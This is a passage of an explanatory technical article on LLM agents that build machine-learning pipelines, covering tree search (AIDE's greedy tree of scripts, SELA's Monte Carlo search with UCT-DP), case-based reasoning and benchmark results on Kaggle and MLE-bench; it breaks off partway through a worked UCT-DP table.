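# Tree search and case-based reasoning in LLM agents that build machine-learning pipelines

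## Building a machine-learning pipeline by search and by reuse

Some large language model (LLM) agents build machine-learning programs by trial and error. Given a dataset and a description of what to predict, an agent writes a program, runs it, checks the score and tries again, sometimes for a whole day. The full program, which turns raw data into predictions, is called a pipeline. Each complete pipeline that the agent can run and score is a candidate solution. Two ideas older than LLMs organise much of this work. Tree search records the candidates as a tree and uses their scores to decide which branch to extend. Case-based reasoning finds a solved problem that resembles the new one and adapts its solution.

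An agent's backbone model is the LLM that does the reasoning and writes the code. An ordinary program called the harness sends the model prompts, runs its code and chooses what to try next. Tree search and case-based reasoning depend mostly on how the harness is designed, so the same backbone model can work with either.

### From a table of houses to a file of predictions

Suppose the task is to predict house prices. Each row of one table describes a house that has been sold, including its floor area, year of construction, neighbourhood, garage and sale price. A second table describes other houses without their prices, which the pipeline must predict.

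Most models cannot use such a table directly. The pipeline first has to convert neighbourhood names to numbers and fill in missing values. A blank in the garage column may be a clerk's omission, or it may mean that the house has no garage, which is useful for predicting its price. The pipeline then adds features, which are columns that make the pattern easier to find, such as the age of the house at sale or the total area of all floors. Next it trains a model, and a common choice for tables is gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The number of trees and their depth are hyperparameters, settings chosen before training starts. Finally, the pipeline evaluates the model and writes a file with one predicted price per house.

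The evaluation needs data that the model did not train on, because a flexible model can reproduce its training prices almost perfectly and still do badly on new houses. Practitioners divide the rows into three sets. The program fits the model on the training set. The model's predictions on the validation set give the validation score, which a person or an agent uses to compare pipelines. Practitioners use the test set only at the end, to compute the test score of the final solution.

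A separate test set is necessary because comparing many pipelines on the validation set makes the best validation score too optimistic. Imagine 100 pipelines of exactly equal quality, whose validation scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The best of the 100 scores will lie, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the true quality, though its pipeline is no better than the rest. Real candidates are scored on the same validation rows, so their errors are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. Noise does harm when it ranks a worse candidate above a better one. The generalization gap is the resulting loss in test performance compared with choosing by the test score itself, which is called oracle selection. Oracle selection can't be used in a real project, where the test answers are unknown, but researchers use it to measure the best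 result that a search had found.

K-fold cross-validation gives a less noisy validation score. The program splits the training rows into k chunks and trains k copies of the model, leaving out a different chunk each time, so that every row gets a prediction from a copy that did not train on it. Training takes roughly k times as much compute.

### AutoML: choosing from a fixed menu

Efforts to automate this work go back well before LLMs, under the name of automated machine learning, or AutoML. Feurer, Klein and colleagues, in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, define the goal as producing test-set predictions for a new dataset, without human input and within a fixed computing budget. They treat the choice of algorithm and the choice of hyperparameters as one problem:

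$$A^*, \lambda^* \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L\left(A^{(j)}_\lambda, D^{(i)}_{train}, D^{(i)}_{valid}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a list of algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of allowed settings for algorithm $j$, and $L$ is the loss (the error) on validation fold $i$ after training on the remaining data. The solution is the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss over the $K$ folds.

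Auto-sklearn chooses among 15 classifiers, 14 ways of preprocessing features and 4 ways of preprocessing data, with 110 hyperparameters in all. It searches these options by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how settings relate to performance, uses the model to choose a promising setting, and updates it with the measured result before choosing the next. The search starts from earlier results. Auto-sklearn's developers ran a 24-hour search on each of 140 datasets and stored the best configuration for each. For a new dataset, the tool computes 38 descriptive statistics, finds the 25 most similar stored datasets and tests their configurations first. This is already reuse of earlier solutions, although the tool reuses lists of settings rather than programs.

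H2O's tool searches more crudely, working through a portfolio of prepared configurations and then sampling settings at random. The tool's developers fixed in advance how much time each algorithm gets. According to its documentation, *H2O AutoML*, it also trains stacked ensembles, in which a further model learns to combine the predictions of the models already trained. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) note in *AMLB*, a benchmark of nine AutoML frameworks, that AutoGluon does no pipeline search or hyperparameter tuning and instead trains a predetermined set of models, which it stacks in layers. AutoGluon users can go from a raw file to predictions with three lines of code. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) report in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that AutoGluon beat 99% of the participating data scientists in two popular Kaggle competitions after four hours of training on the raw data.

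A fixed menu can work very well on an ordinary table, but it is limited by what the menu leaves out. Gijsbers and colleagues had to exclude datasets with free-form text and time-ordered data from their benchmark because most of the frameworks did not support them. In *SELA*, a paper on an LLM agent that searches over pipelines, Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that the older tools concentrate on tuning and combining models and neglect data preparation and feature engineering. In the house-price example, no menu item will join a separate file of school locations to the table and compute the distance from each house to the nearest school.

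An LLM can write that step because it writes the whole program and can draw on the task description and any available software library. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), who describe another search agent in *AIDE*, argue that the LLM's existing knowledge also steers the search towards sensible programs, so fewer trials are wasted. However, a generated program may crash, which a menu item seldom does, and Chi and colleagues observe that LLM agents tend to produce much the same code repeatedly, even over many attempts. A system can also combine the two approaches. *MLZero* (2025), a system of several LLM agents, lists AutoGluon among its tools, with a note that it works best on purely tabular data and does not work with images.

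### The task as an optimisation problem

Jiang and colleagues state the agent's task in one line:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the space of possible solutions, meaning all the programs the agent might write, $h(s)$ is the score of program $s$, usually its validation score, and $s^*$ is the program with the highest score. When the metric is an error, as in predicting house prices, $h(s)$ is the negative of that error. The AutoML formula above is the special case in which $\mathcal{S}$ contains only a fixed list of options.

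They call $h$ stateless, meaning that a program's score depends only on that program and not on earlier attempts. Many general-purpose agents instead keep their whole history in one growing transcript and choose each action based on all of it, and the transcript eventually fills the LLM's context window (the limited amount of text it can process at once). If each candidate is scored independently, the harness can store the candidates in a tree, return to any of them, and show the backbone model only a short summary of the others.

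The problem is harder than the formula makes it look. Programs have no gradient to follow, so the agent has to run each one to learn its value, and a single run may take hours. If a pipeline trains for one hour, a 24-hour session allows at most 24 evaluations one after another. The scores are also noisy. The agent measures something closer to $h(s) = q(s) + \varepsilon$, where $q(s)$ is the true quality of the program on fresh data and $\varepsilon$ is an error that comes from the particular validation rows and from randomness in training. A longer search finds better programs, but it also finds more programs that score well because the error happened to favor them.

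A search of this kind has two parts, operators and a search policy. An operator is an action that makes a new candidate, such as drafting one from scratch, debugging a broken one, improving a working one, or combining two into a third. The search policy is the rule that picks which earlier candidate to work on next. The simplest policy always works on the best candidate so far, which is quick but can get stuck on a mediocre idea that happened to score well early.

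### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a policy with a built-in remedy for getting stuck. Kocsis and Szepesvári, and separately Coulom, introduced it in 2006 for programs that play the board game Go, where it soon lifted play from an average amateur standard to an advanced one. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, review the method and its later variants. In a game, each node of the tree is a position and each edge is a move. In pipeline building a node may stand for a whole program or for one decision on the way to a program, such as which features to create. The algorithm repeats four phases:

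1. Selection. Start at the root and move down the existing tree, choosing a branch at each node by a fixed rule, until the path reaches the edge of what the tree contains.
2. Expansion. Add at least one new child node there.
3. Simulation. Play the game out from the new node to its end with random moves and note the result. For a pipeline, this means building the program, running it and scoring it.
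4. Backpropagation. Carry the result back up the path to the root, updating the visit count and average score of every node on the way.

One full cycle, here one pipeline built, run and scored, is a rollout.

The usual rule for selection is UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees. At node $x$ it chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A(x)} \left\{ Q(x,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(x)}{N(x,a)}} \right\}$$

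$A(x)$ is the set of actions available at $x$, and $Q(x,a)$ is the average result so far of taking action $a$ there. $N(x)$ is the number of earlier visits to $x$, and $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ from $x$. The first term favours branches that have done well, while the second favours branches with few trials and shrinks as they are tried more. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. Świechowski and colleagues give $\sqrt{2}$ as the usual first value to test when results lie between 0 and 1.

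Suppose the search has passed through a node ten times. Seven rollouts used boosted trees, with an average score of 0.80, and three used a neural network, with an average of 0.70. With $C = \sqrt{2}$, the total is 0.80 + 0.81 = 1.61 for boosted trees and 0.70 + 1.24 = 1.94 for the network, so the next rollout uses the network despite its lower average. With $C = 0.1$, the totals are about 0.86 and 0.79, so the next rollout uses boosted trees.

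Monte Carlo tree search is harder to apply to pipelines than to Go for several reasons. A random playout of a board game takes little compute, so a program can average the results of a great many, whereas an agent whose pipeline takes an hour to run has perhaps two dozen rollouts in total. Standard UCT also tries every action once before comparing them, so a node with ten options uses up ten rollouts. Chi and colleagues changed the formula in SELA for this reason. Scores may also need rescaling, since an error measured in dollars does not lie between 0 and 1. Finally, choosing the move with the best average result suits Go, but the goal in pipeline building is the single best program, which may be in a branch with a poor average.

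### Case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning starts from a problem that someone has already solved, whereas search offers little guidance on where to start. The approach grew out of work on memory and reminding in the early 1980s, and Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave it the form that later authors cite: retrieve the most similar earlier case, reuse its solution, revise that solution after testing it, and retain whatever is likely to help in future. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of another patient seen two weeks earlier. If the two have important symptoms in common, the physician can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment as a guide.

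For the house prices, the agent might search its case bank, the store of earlier problems and solutions, and retrieve a pipeline that predicted used-car prices. It can keep some parts, such as predicting the logarithm of the price so that a few very expensive items do not dominate the error, but it has to drop the columns for mileage and engine size. The agent runs the adapted program on the house data, reads the score or error message, fixes any problems and runs it again. It then adds the house-price pipeline to the bank, where it may help with a later task on rents. Aamodt and Plaza recommend storing failures and their causes as well, so that the system avoids repeating its mistakes.

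Reuse depends on how the agent judges similarity. Aamodt and Plaza remark that a physician should be reminded of an earlier patient by symptoms, not hair colour. They distinguish retrieval by surface features from retrieval that uses domain knowledge to explain why two cases match. An agent that compares only the wording of two task descriptions can make the same kind of mistake as a physician who goes by hair colour, since two tables may both concern prices and still need quite different models.

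Retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which a system fetches relevant documents and places them in an LLM's prompt, sounds like the same thing. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DS-Agent*, set the two side by side. In their notation, plain retrieval-augmented generation is

$$p_{RAG}(y \mid \tau) = \sum_c p_R(c \mid \tau)\, p_{LLM}(y \mid c, \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the task, $c$ a retrieved case, $y$ the solution, $p_R$ the retriever and $p_{LLM}$ the language model. The system retrieves on the strength of the task description, generates an answer and stops. In case-based reasoning the feedback $l$ from the previous attempt enters both factors, which become $p_R(c \mid \tau, l)$ and $p_{LLM}(y \mid c, \tau, l)$. A bad score can therefore change which case the system uses as well as what it makes of the case. The other difference is retention: good solutions go into the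 case bank, and the system improves with experience although nobody retrains the LLM. Revision costs evaluations, however, just as search does, and the feedback is as noisy as any other validation score. A good case improves the starting point but does not remove the need to test.

### Kaggle, medals and percentile ranks

Most tests of these agents use Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks entrants on a leaderboard and awards medals to the best. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into an offline benchmark that gives an agent up to 24 hours per competition and compares its score with the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so many of the benchmark's test sets are new splits of the public training data, which makes the comparison with human entrants approximate. The main metric is the medal rate,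 the share of runs whose score would have won at least a bronze medal. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 when there are 250 to 999, and the top 10% when there are more. The percentile rank, the share of human leaderboard entries that a solution beats, also gives credit for results short of a medal. In the Kaggle competition on house prices, the agent of Jiang and colleagues placed 1,357th among 4,978 teams, a percentile rank of 72.74, but bronze would have required 497th place or better under the rule for large fields.

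## AIDE: a tree of whole programs

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, applies the optimisation formula above almost literally. The company Weco AI released the software in April 2024, and Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work there, published a paper on it in February 2025. Each node of AIDE's tree is a complete Python script that loads the data, trains a model, prints a validation score and writes its predictions to a file. Each edge is one attempt by the backbone model to repair or improve the parent's script, and the child node holds the resulting script.

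Since every node is a whole program, any working node can serve as the final answer. But the harness has to run the entire program after every change. When the backbone model changes one column in the house-price script, the harness also repeats the unchanged data preparation.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The paper sets out the method in nine lines of pseudocode:

1. The solution tree $T_0$ starts empty.
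2. The base solution $s$, meaning the script to work from, starts as $s_0$, an empty script that forms the root.
3. Lines 4 to 7 repeat for $n = 1, 2, \dots, N$. The documentation of the open-source package, Weco's *AIDE ML*, gives 20 rounds as the default.
4. $s_n \leftarrow f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1}))$. The coding operator $f$ sends the backbone model the base script and a summary $\Sigma$ of the tree so far, and gets back a new script.
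5. $v_n \leftarrow h(s_n)$. The harness runs the new script and takes down its validation score.
6. The harness records the result. The new tree $T_n$ is the old one plus a node that holds the script and its score, joined by an edge to the parent.
7. $s \leftarrow \pi(T_n)$. The search policy $\pi$ picks the script to work from in the next round.
8. The loop ends.
9. The harness returns the script with the best score among all those in the tree.

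The backbone model writes code in line 4, while an ordinary program chooses which branch to extend and when to stop. Line 9 uses the same validation scores that guided the search, so the winning score tends to be too optimistic.

### Draft, debug or improve

AIDE chooses its next step by a fixed rule. It drafts new scripts until it has enough initial solutions, five by default. After that, it debugs a broken script if the tree has one that has not already gone through too many repairs. Otherwise, it improves the best working script.

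The released software makes some of these choices at random. Once the drafts exist, AIDE randomly decides whether to debug in a given round, and if so, it picks a random broken script that has no children. If none of its scripts works, it drafts again. The settings matter for long runs. Chan and colleagues, who ran AIDE on MLE-bench at OpenAI, set the probability of debugging to 1 and the depth limit to 20, so repairs always came before improvements.

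Each of the three operators has its own prompt. When drafting, the backbone model outlines a brief plan, such as a network architecture or an idea for features, and then writes a single-file program that implements it. The model is prompted to keep each draft fairly simple and unlike the earlier ones, with no combining of models and no tuning. When debugging, it receives the broken script and its error output and tries to fix the fault while keeping the overall approach. When improving, it receives a working script and must propose exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser or an extra regularisation term (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise).

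Limiting each new script to one atomic change makes the effect of that change measurable. If a script adds two features and switches the model, and the error falls, nobody can tell which change helped or whether one of them did harm. However, a single small change often moves the score by less than the noise in the validation set. Some improvements also need two changes together, as when a larger network helps only with stronger regularisation. The larger network alone scores worse than its parent, so the policy goes back to the parent and may never test the pair.

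Two devices keep the prompts short. The summary $\Sigma$ replaces the full history with each earlier attempt's main idea, score, hyperparameter settings and any useful debugging hints. The data preview is a short, fixed note of facts such as the number of rows and the column names, so the model does not have to rediscover them. For the house prices, it would list a garage column but not explain why some values are missing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the preview falls short of a full exploratory data analysis.

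### Where the score comes from

In practice, each script calculates its own score, although line 5 presents $h$ as an external evaluator. The prompt instructs the backbone model to hold out some validation data and print the metric. A second LLM call then reads the output and reports whether the run failed, the metric's value and whether lower is better.

This arrangement can fail without a crash. In *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built at Visa Research for inspecting AIDE's trees, and they had five machine-learning scientists use it. One scientist had asked for a ranking metric on validation data and found that some scripts computed it on the training data, while others computed it wrongly and still printed a number. This is serious under a greedy policy, because a script scored on its own training rows may look like the best in the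 tree, and every later improvement would then build on it. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user supply separate code for the metric.

### An invented run on the house prices

The example run below uses invented scores. The metric is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual prices. Lower is better, and an error of 0.13 means predictions are typically off by about 13%. To keep the tree small, this version of AIDE stops after three drafts.

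| Node | Operator | Parent | Script or change | Validation error (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | Root | Boosted trees on the raw columns | 0.140 |
| 2 | Draft | Root | Linear regression on the logarithm of the price | 0.146 |
| 3 | Draft | Root | Neural network | Crashed |
| 4 | Debug | 3 | Correct the size of the input layer | 0.190 |
| 5 | Improve | 1 | Train the boosted trees on the logarithm of the price | 0.131 |
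| 6 | Improve | 5 | Add total floor area and age at sale | 0.126 |
| 7 | Improve | 6 | Use more trees, each with a smaller effect | 0.127 |
| 8 | Improve | 6 | Use deeper trees | 0.128 |

The drafts cover three different kinds of model, which gives the search some variety at the start. Node 3 crashes, so AIDE uses the next round to repair it, and the repaired neural network performs poorly. From then on AIDE works only on the best script. Node 5 improves on node 1, node 6 improves on node 5, and after six rounds the error has fallen by a tenth. Greedy selection is most useful in runs like this, because it wastes no rounds on weak branches and each gain builds on the last.

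Nodes 7 and 8 both fail to beat node 6, so the policy will select node 6 in every round from round nine on until a child beats it. Suppose the two new features would help the linear regression even more, bringing it to 0.125, and averaging its predictions with those of the boosted trees would give 0.118. AIDE will not return to the linear regression in node 2, because it scored 0.146 in its crudest form. The backbone model could still propose adding a linear model to node 6, since the summary lists node 2, but the policy does not direct it to.

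The 0.001 gap between nodes 6 and 7 could easily be noise from the choice of validation rows. Node 7 might do better on new houses, but AIDE builds on node 6 and would return it if the run ended here.

### What real trees look like

Wang and colleagues ran AIDE 20 times on the same house-price competition with each of five backbone models, using five drafts and 30 nodes per run, which produced 100 trees and 3,000 scripts. In one tree, nodes 23 to 29 were all attempts to improve node 22, and none of them did. Nodes 16 to 29 all scored between about 0.121 and 0.124, and they doubt whether differences this small mean anything.

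Many of these attempts were duplicates. To compare scripts, Wang and colleagues reduced each one to its syntax tree and stripped out comments, print statements and variable names, leaving only differences in function. By that test the scripts in nodes 23 to 29 were identical, and so were those in nodes 16 to 19. They trace the repeats to the rounds in which AIDE was improving node 12 and, later, node 22. Each time, the model got the same parent script and much the same prompt, and AIDE does nothing to enforce variety among the children of a node. A duplicate wastes little time on the house-prices task. In OpenAI's MLE-bench set-up, where a single script may run for nine hours, one duplicate could use up more than a third of the 24 hours allowed.

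The short prompts also let AIDE repeat mistakes. The Python environment in these runs lacked XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. In one tree, AIDE hit the resulting error, fixed it by switching to another library, and eight nodes later imported XGBoost again while repairing a different script. The debugging prompt included only the current script, with no record of earlier repairs. In other cases, fixing one bug introduced a second, and fixing the second brought back the first. One backbone model used LightGBM, another missing library, so often that in a typical run all five drafts crashed. With no working script to improve, AIDE kept drafting and produced a wide, shallow tree of mostly failed scripts. One of the scientists pointed out that the model might have done much better with the library installed.

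The Visa team also changed the greedy rule. Instead of always taking the best node, they draw a node at random, with probabilities from a softmax function that favours better scores. For an error $e_i$ this could be

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(-e_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the draw favours the best node. In the invented tree above, with $\tau = 0.01$, node 6 would have a 27% chance of selection and the neglected linear regression about 4%. With $\tau = 0.001$, node 6 would have 66% and the linear regression practically none. Wang and colleagues report that the change led to better solutions in certain applications, especially with careful tuning of the temperature, but they give no scores for it. Other groups have since run AIDE's three operators under several different search policies, and a later section covers those controlled comparisons.

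### Kaggle results in 2024

In its own tests, Weco ran AIDE on 16 tabular Kaggle competitions with GPT-4 Turbo as the underlying model. The team submitted the predictions to Kaggle by hand in February 2024 and recorded the resulting ranks.

| Method | Average share of human entrants beaten | Competitions above the human median |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| Person using ChatGPT | 41.2% | 18.75% |
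| H2O AutoML | 35.3% | 18.75% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 0% |

AIDE beats H2O, the tool with prepared configurations from the previous section, by a large margin, but H2O searched for only ten minutes per competition. AutoGPT, a general tool that plans a task and then carries out the steps, also had a ten-minute limit. The person using ChatGPT stopped at the first valid submission, so that row measures only a first working attempt. The comparison is stronger evidence for making repeated attempts than for organizing them in a tree.

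AIDE's results varied widely between competitions. It beat 92% of entrants in a competition on bicycle rentals and 13% in one of Kaggle's monthly practice contests. In the paper's table of results by competition, the column that records whether AIDE finished above the median appears to be inverted. AIDE beat more than half of the entrants in all eight competitions marked "False", including the one on bicycle rentals, and fewer than half in all eight marked "True". Because there are eight of each, the inversion doesn't affect the reported total of 50% above the median.

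Beating half the entrants is also not nearly enough for a medal. All 16 competitions had more than 1,000 teams, so bronze would have required a place in the top 10%. Only the bicycle-rental result, 262nd of 3,243, would have earned one, for a medal rate of about 6%.

On Weco's full set of 63 competitions, which added images and time series, AIDE beat 48.2% of entrants on average and finished above the median in 49.2% of the competitions. Jiang and colleagues estimated these ranks by holding back part of each competition's training data, so the estimates are less exact than the ranks for the 16 tabular competitions. A run on most competitions cost under $1.50 in LLM fees at early 2024 prices, and the most expensive cost about $2.50.

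Chan and colleagues doubted that the success rate would carry over to harder problems. In their tests on MLE-bench, the models available when Weco announced AIDE would have beaten the median human only about 10% of the time. They concluded that Weco's competitions were easier than those in MLE-bench.

### The original MLE-bench runs

OpenAI ran each agent on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). It first fixed some problems in AIDE, for instance by shortening very long data previews and making the software treat any script that produced no submission file as broken. AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview then reached a medal rate of 16.9%, the best result in the original paper.

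OpenAI ran GPT-4o in three harnesses, so the results show how much the harness contributed. The model won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose agents that choose their own actions through a set of tools. OpenHands produced valid submissions almost as often as AIDE (52.0% against 54.9%), so AIDE's advantage over it lay mostly in the quality of the submissions. Chan and colleagues found that OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. AIDE's outer loop kept prompting the model until the time ran out or the tree reached 500 nodes. A plain loop that kept prompting the model might have produced part of the same gain, but these runs cannot show how much.

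AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands when both used GPT-4o. Weco advertises that AIDE won four times as many, and the AIDE paper makes a similar claim, but that ratio comes from running AIDE with o1-preview and OpenHands with the weaker GPT-4o.

More time helped GPT-4o only a little. With 100 hours per competition and up to 5,000 nodes, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Most of the medals came in the first few hours. The OpenAI team graded AIDE's current best script every hour, and the number of medals sometimes fell. They attribute these drops to AIDE's imperfect way of choosing its best attempt, an example of the generalization gap.

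Starting new runs raised the medal rate more than extending a single run. The researchers estimated the chance that at least one of several separate runs would win a medal, which was 17.0% for GPT-4o with six runs and 34.1% for o1-preview with eight. Six 24-hour runs use more compute than one 100-hour run, and the estimate is a form of oracle selection because it assumes that someone can tell which run won. Even so, the gap between 17.0% and the 11.8% from one 100-hour run is what one would expect if a single greedy tree often settles on a mediocre idea and stays there, since each new run begins with fresh drafts.

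Jiang and colleagues also compare o1-preview with and without AIDE on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions that OpenAI's engineers judged least complex. AIDE raised the medal rate from 7.6% to 36.4%, the share of valid submissions from 63.6% to 92.4%, and the share of results above the human median from 13.6% to 59.1%. The paper does not describe how o1-preview worked without AIDE. If it wrote one script and stopped, most of the difference may come from being able to run code and try again, which any agent with a code interpreter can do.

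### RE-Bench: ahead at six hours, behind later

METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, tested AIDE on harder tasks. Its benchmark RE-Bench has seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions, and METR compared the agents with human experts. According to Jiang and colleagues, AIDE with o1-preview outscored the experts on average within the first six hours, but the experts overtook it when they had more time.

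AIDE took an early lead because an LLM writes a working script much faster than a person, so it completed many more rounds of trying and measuring. Its advantage was greatest on a task that asks for a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. A kernel is short and its speed is easy to measure, so it is clear whether each change helped. AIDE's kernel beat those of all nine human experts, who had up to 64 hours.

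Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss of AIDE's lead to the same design. Its greedy policy can settle on a local optimum, a solution that no single small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. AIDE also fell short on tasks with larger codebases or where one improvement takes several steps of interaction. On a task about building an agent for programming problems in Rust, it kept patching the same solution when it needed a new strategy. Human experts could use the extra hours to study the problem and change direction, while AIDE mostly used them to generate more children of the same node.

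### AIDE with newer backbone models

AIDE became a standard baseline, so rival teams keep running it with newer models. Weco lists later systems from Meta, Sakana AI and Shanghai Jiao Tong University among the research built on it or with it. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) at Google compared AIDE with their own search agent. They gave every agent 24 hours per competition, one GPU, three runs and no outside store of solutions. The table combines their results with OpenAI's.

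| Backbone model in AIDE | Valid submissions | Medal rate, all 75 competitions | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 3.0% | Chan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.6% | Chan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% | Chan and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | Chan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 23.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 32.4% | Chen and colleagues |

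OpenAI's machines had three times as many processor cores and twice the memory of Google's, but Google's had a more powerful GPU, so small differences between the two teams' results mean little. The range from 3.0% to 32.4% is much too wide for hardware to explain. The harness stayed nearly the same, and nearly all of the increase came from the backbone model.

Dividing the medal rate by the rate of valid submissions gives the share of valid submissions that won a medal. This share was about 16% with GPT-4o and about 20% with o1-preview, so most of the improvement between them came from getting more scripts to work. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview it was about 39%, although valid submissions were no more common than with o1-preview, so the improvement came from better pipelines. AIDE still failed to produce a valid submission in about one attempt in six with the newer model.

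Those failures are concentrated in the hard competitions, which OpenAI's engineers estimated would take an experienced person more than ten hours, not counting training time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy and medium competitions but about the same on the hard ones. On the Lite subset, it won medals in 53.0% of attempts, up from 36.4%. On the 15 hardest competitions, it won medals in 17.8% of attempts, compared with 15.6%, a difference within measurement error, and valid submissions fell from 68.9% to 55.6%.

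AIDE remained cheap to run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made about 290 LLM calls per competition, costing $10.60. Each script takes one call to write and another to read its output, so AIDE tried at most about 150 scripts in a day.

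## SELA: Monte Carlo tree search over the stages of a pipeline

AIDE keeps changing its best script, so it rarely returns to an idea whose first crude version scored badly. Chi and colleagues released SELA (Tree-Search Enhanced LLM Agents) in October 2024, using Monte Carlo tree search to keep more branches under consideration. Each node in SELA's tree is a piece of advice about one stage of the pipeline instead of a script, and a path down from the root is a plan for an experiment. The backbone model writes the advice, a formula chooses the path, and a separate agent turns the path into code.

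### From a pool of insights to a plan

Before the search starts, SELA gives the backbone model the problem description and some facts about the dataset, and asks for several suggestions for each of five stages. Chi and colleagues call each suggestion an insight. For the house prices, an invented pool might include the following:

| Stage | One insight from the pool (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exploratory data analysis | Check whether missing garage values belong to houses with no garage |
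| Data preprocessing | Predict the logarithm of the price |
| Feature engineering | Add total floor area and age at sale |
| Model training | Average the predictions of boosted trees and a linear regression |
| Model evaluation | Use five-fold cross-validation |

The root of the tree is a plan without any insights. Each level below it adds an insight for the next stage, so a path that reaches the bottom has one insight for every stage. When a path stops higher up, the executing agent decides how to handle the remaining stages. With five insights per stage, the tree would have 5⁵ = 3,125 complete paths, but Chi and colleagues ran SELA for only ten rollouts.

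The pool of insights gives SELA variety that AIDE gets only from its opening drafts. In the invented AIDE run, the search never tried averaging boosted trees with a linear regression because the regression had scored poorly alone. SELA's pool can include that combination from the start, whatever the regression scores. But the backbone model writes the whole pool before it has any results, and the search can only combine insights from that pool.

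### Data Interpreter, the agent that writes the code

SELA passes each path to Data Interpreter (Hong, Lin et al., 2024), an agent that works in two layers. The upper layer is a graph of tasks that shows which ones depend on the results of others. Data Interpreter normally draws up this graph from the user's request, but in SELA the five stages and the chosen insights determine the tasks. The lower layer breaks each task into short pieces of code that the agent can run and check one at a time.

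If a piece of code fails, the backbone model reads the error and rewrites the code, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the task still fails, Data Interpreter makes a new plan and compares it with the old one. It keeps the finished tasks up to the point where the two plans first differ and runs only the tasks after that. The agent can therefore keep its cleaned data when the feature-engineering code crashes. AIDE would record the same crash as a broken node and need a separate round of the search to repair it.

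### Stages compared with whole programs

SELA's tree records decisions that many pipelines can share, whereas AIDE's tree records edits, with a complete script at every node. If three pipelines in SELA predict the logarithm of the price and differ afterwards, the node for that decision holds the average of their scores. This average gives some evidence about the decision itself, which a single edit to one script cannot provide.

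SELA assumes that a pipeline divides into five ordered stages, but some changes don't fit that structure. A neural network may need different preprocessing from boosted trees, yet SELA fixes the preprocessing before it chooses the model. It also keeps separate averages for each path, so if an insight about floor area works well below one preprocessing node, the same insight below another starts with no record. MCTS does not require a tree of stages, and later researchers have run it over trees of whole programs.

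SELA saves the code for each stage of every path it has tried. When a new path shares its first three stages with an old one, Data Interpreter reruns the saved code for those stages and writes new code only for the rest. This reduces the number of LLM calls, since the backbone model doesn't write and debug the same preprocessing twice. Computing time falls less, because the saved code still has to run.

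The cache also removes a source of randomness, since an LLM given the same instruction twice may write two different programs. Suppose two paths share the instruction "fill in missing values" and differ only in the model they train. If the LLM rewrote the first stage for each path, one might fill the gaps with medians and the other with zeros, and the difference in their scores would reflect both the filling and the model. With cached code, the two paths differ only where their insights differ. The drawback is that a clumsy first implementation of a good insight stays in the cache, and every later path through that node reuses it.

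### UCT-DP: going deeper before trying everything

With five insights at each level, standard UCT would use half of SELA's ten rollouts on the first stage alone. Chi and colleagues call their altered formula UCT-DP, for "depth-preferred":

$$\text{UCT-DP}(x) = \frac{v(x)}{n(x)} + \alpha_{explore}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{visits}(x_{parent})}{n(x)}}$$

$$n(x) = \begin{cases}\alpha_{unvisited} & \text{if } n_{visits}(x)=0\\ n_{visits}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

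Here $v(x)$ is the sum of the validation scores of all rollouts that passed through node $x$, and $n_{visits}$ is the number of those rollouts. The constant $\alpha_{explore}$ corresponds to $C$ in standard UCT. The new constant, $\alpha_{unvisited}$, is a value between 0 and 1 used as the visit count of a node the search has not tried. Standard UCT in effect sets it to zero, which makes the bonus for an untried node infinite.

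In this example, a parent node has four visits, with $\alpha_{explore} = 1.4$ and $\alpha_{unvisited} = 0.8$. Child A has three visits and a mean score of 0.7, child B has one visit and a score of 0.6, and child C has not been visited.

| Child | Visits | Mean score | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.70 | 1.4 × √(1.386 / 3) = 0.95 | 1.65 |
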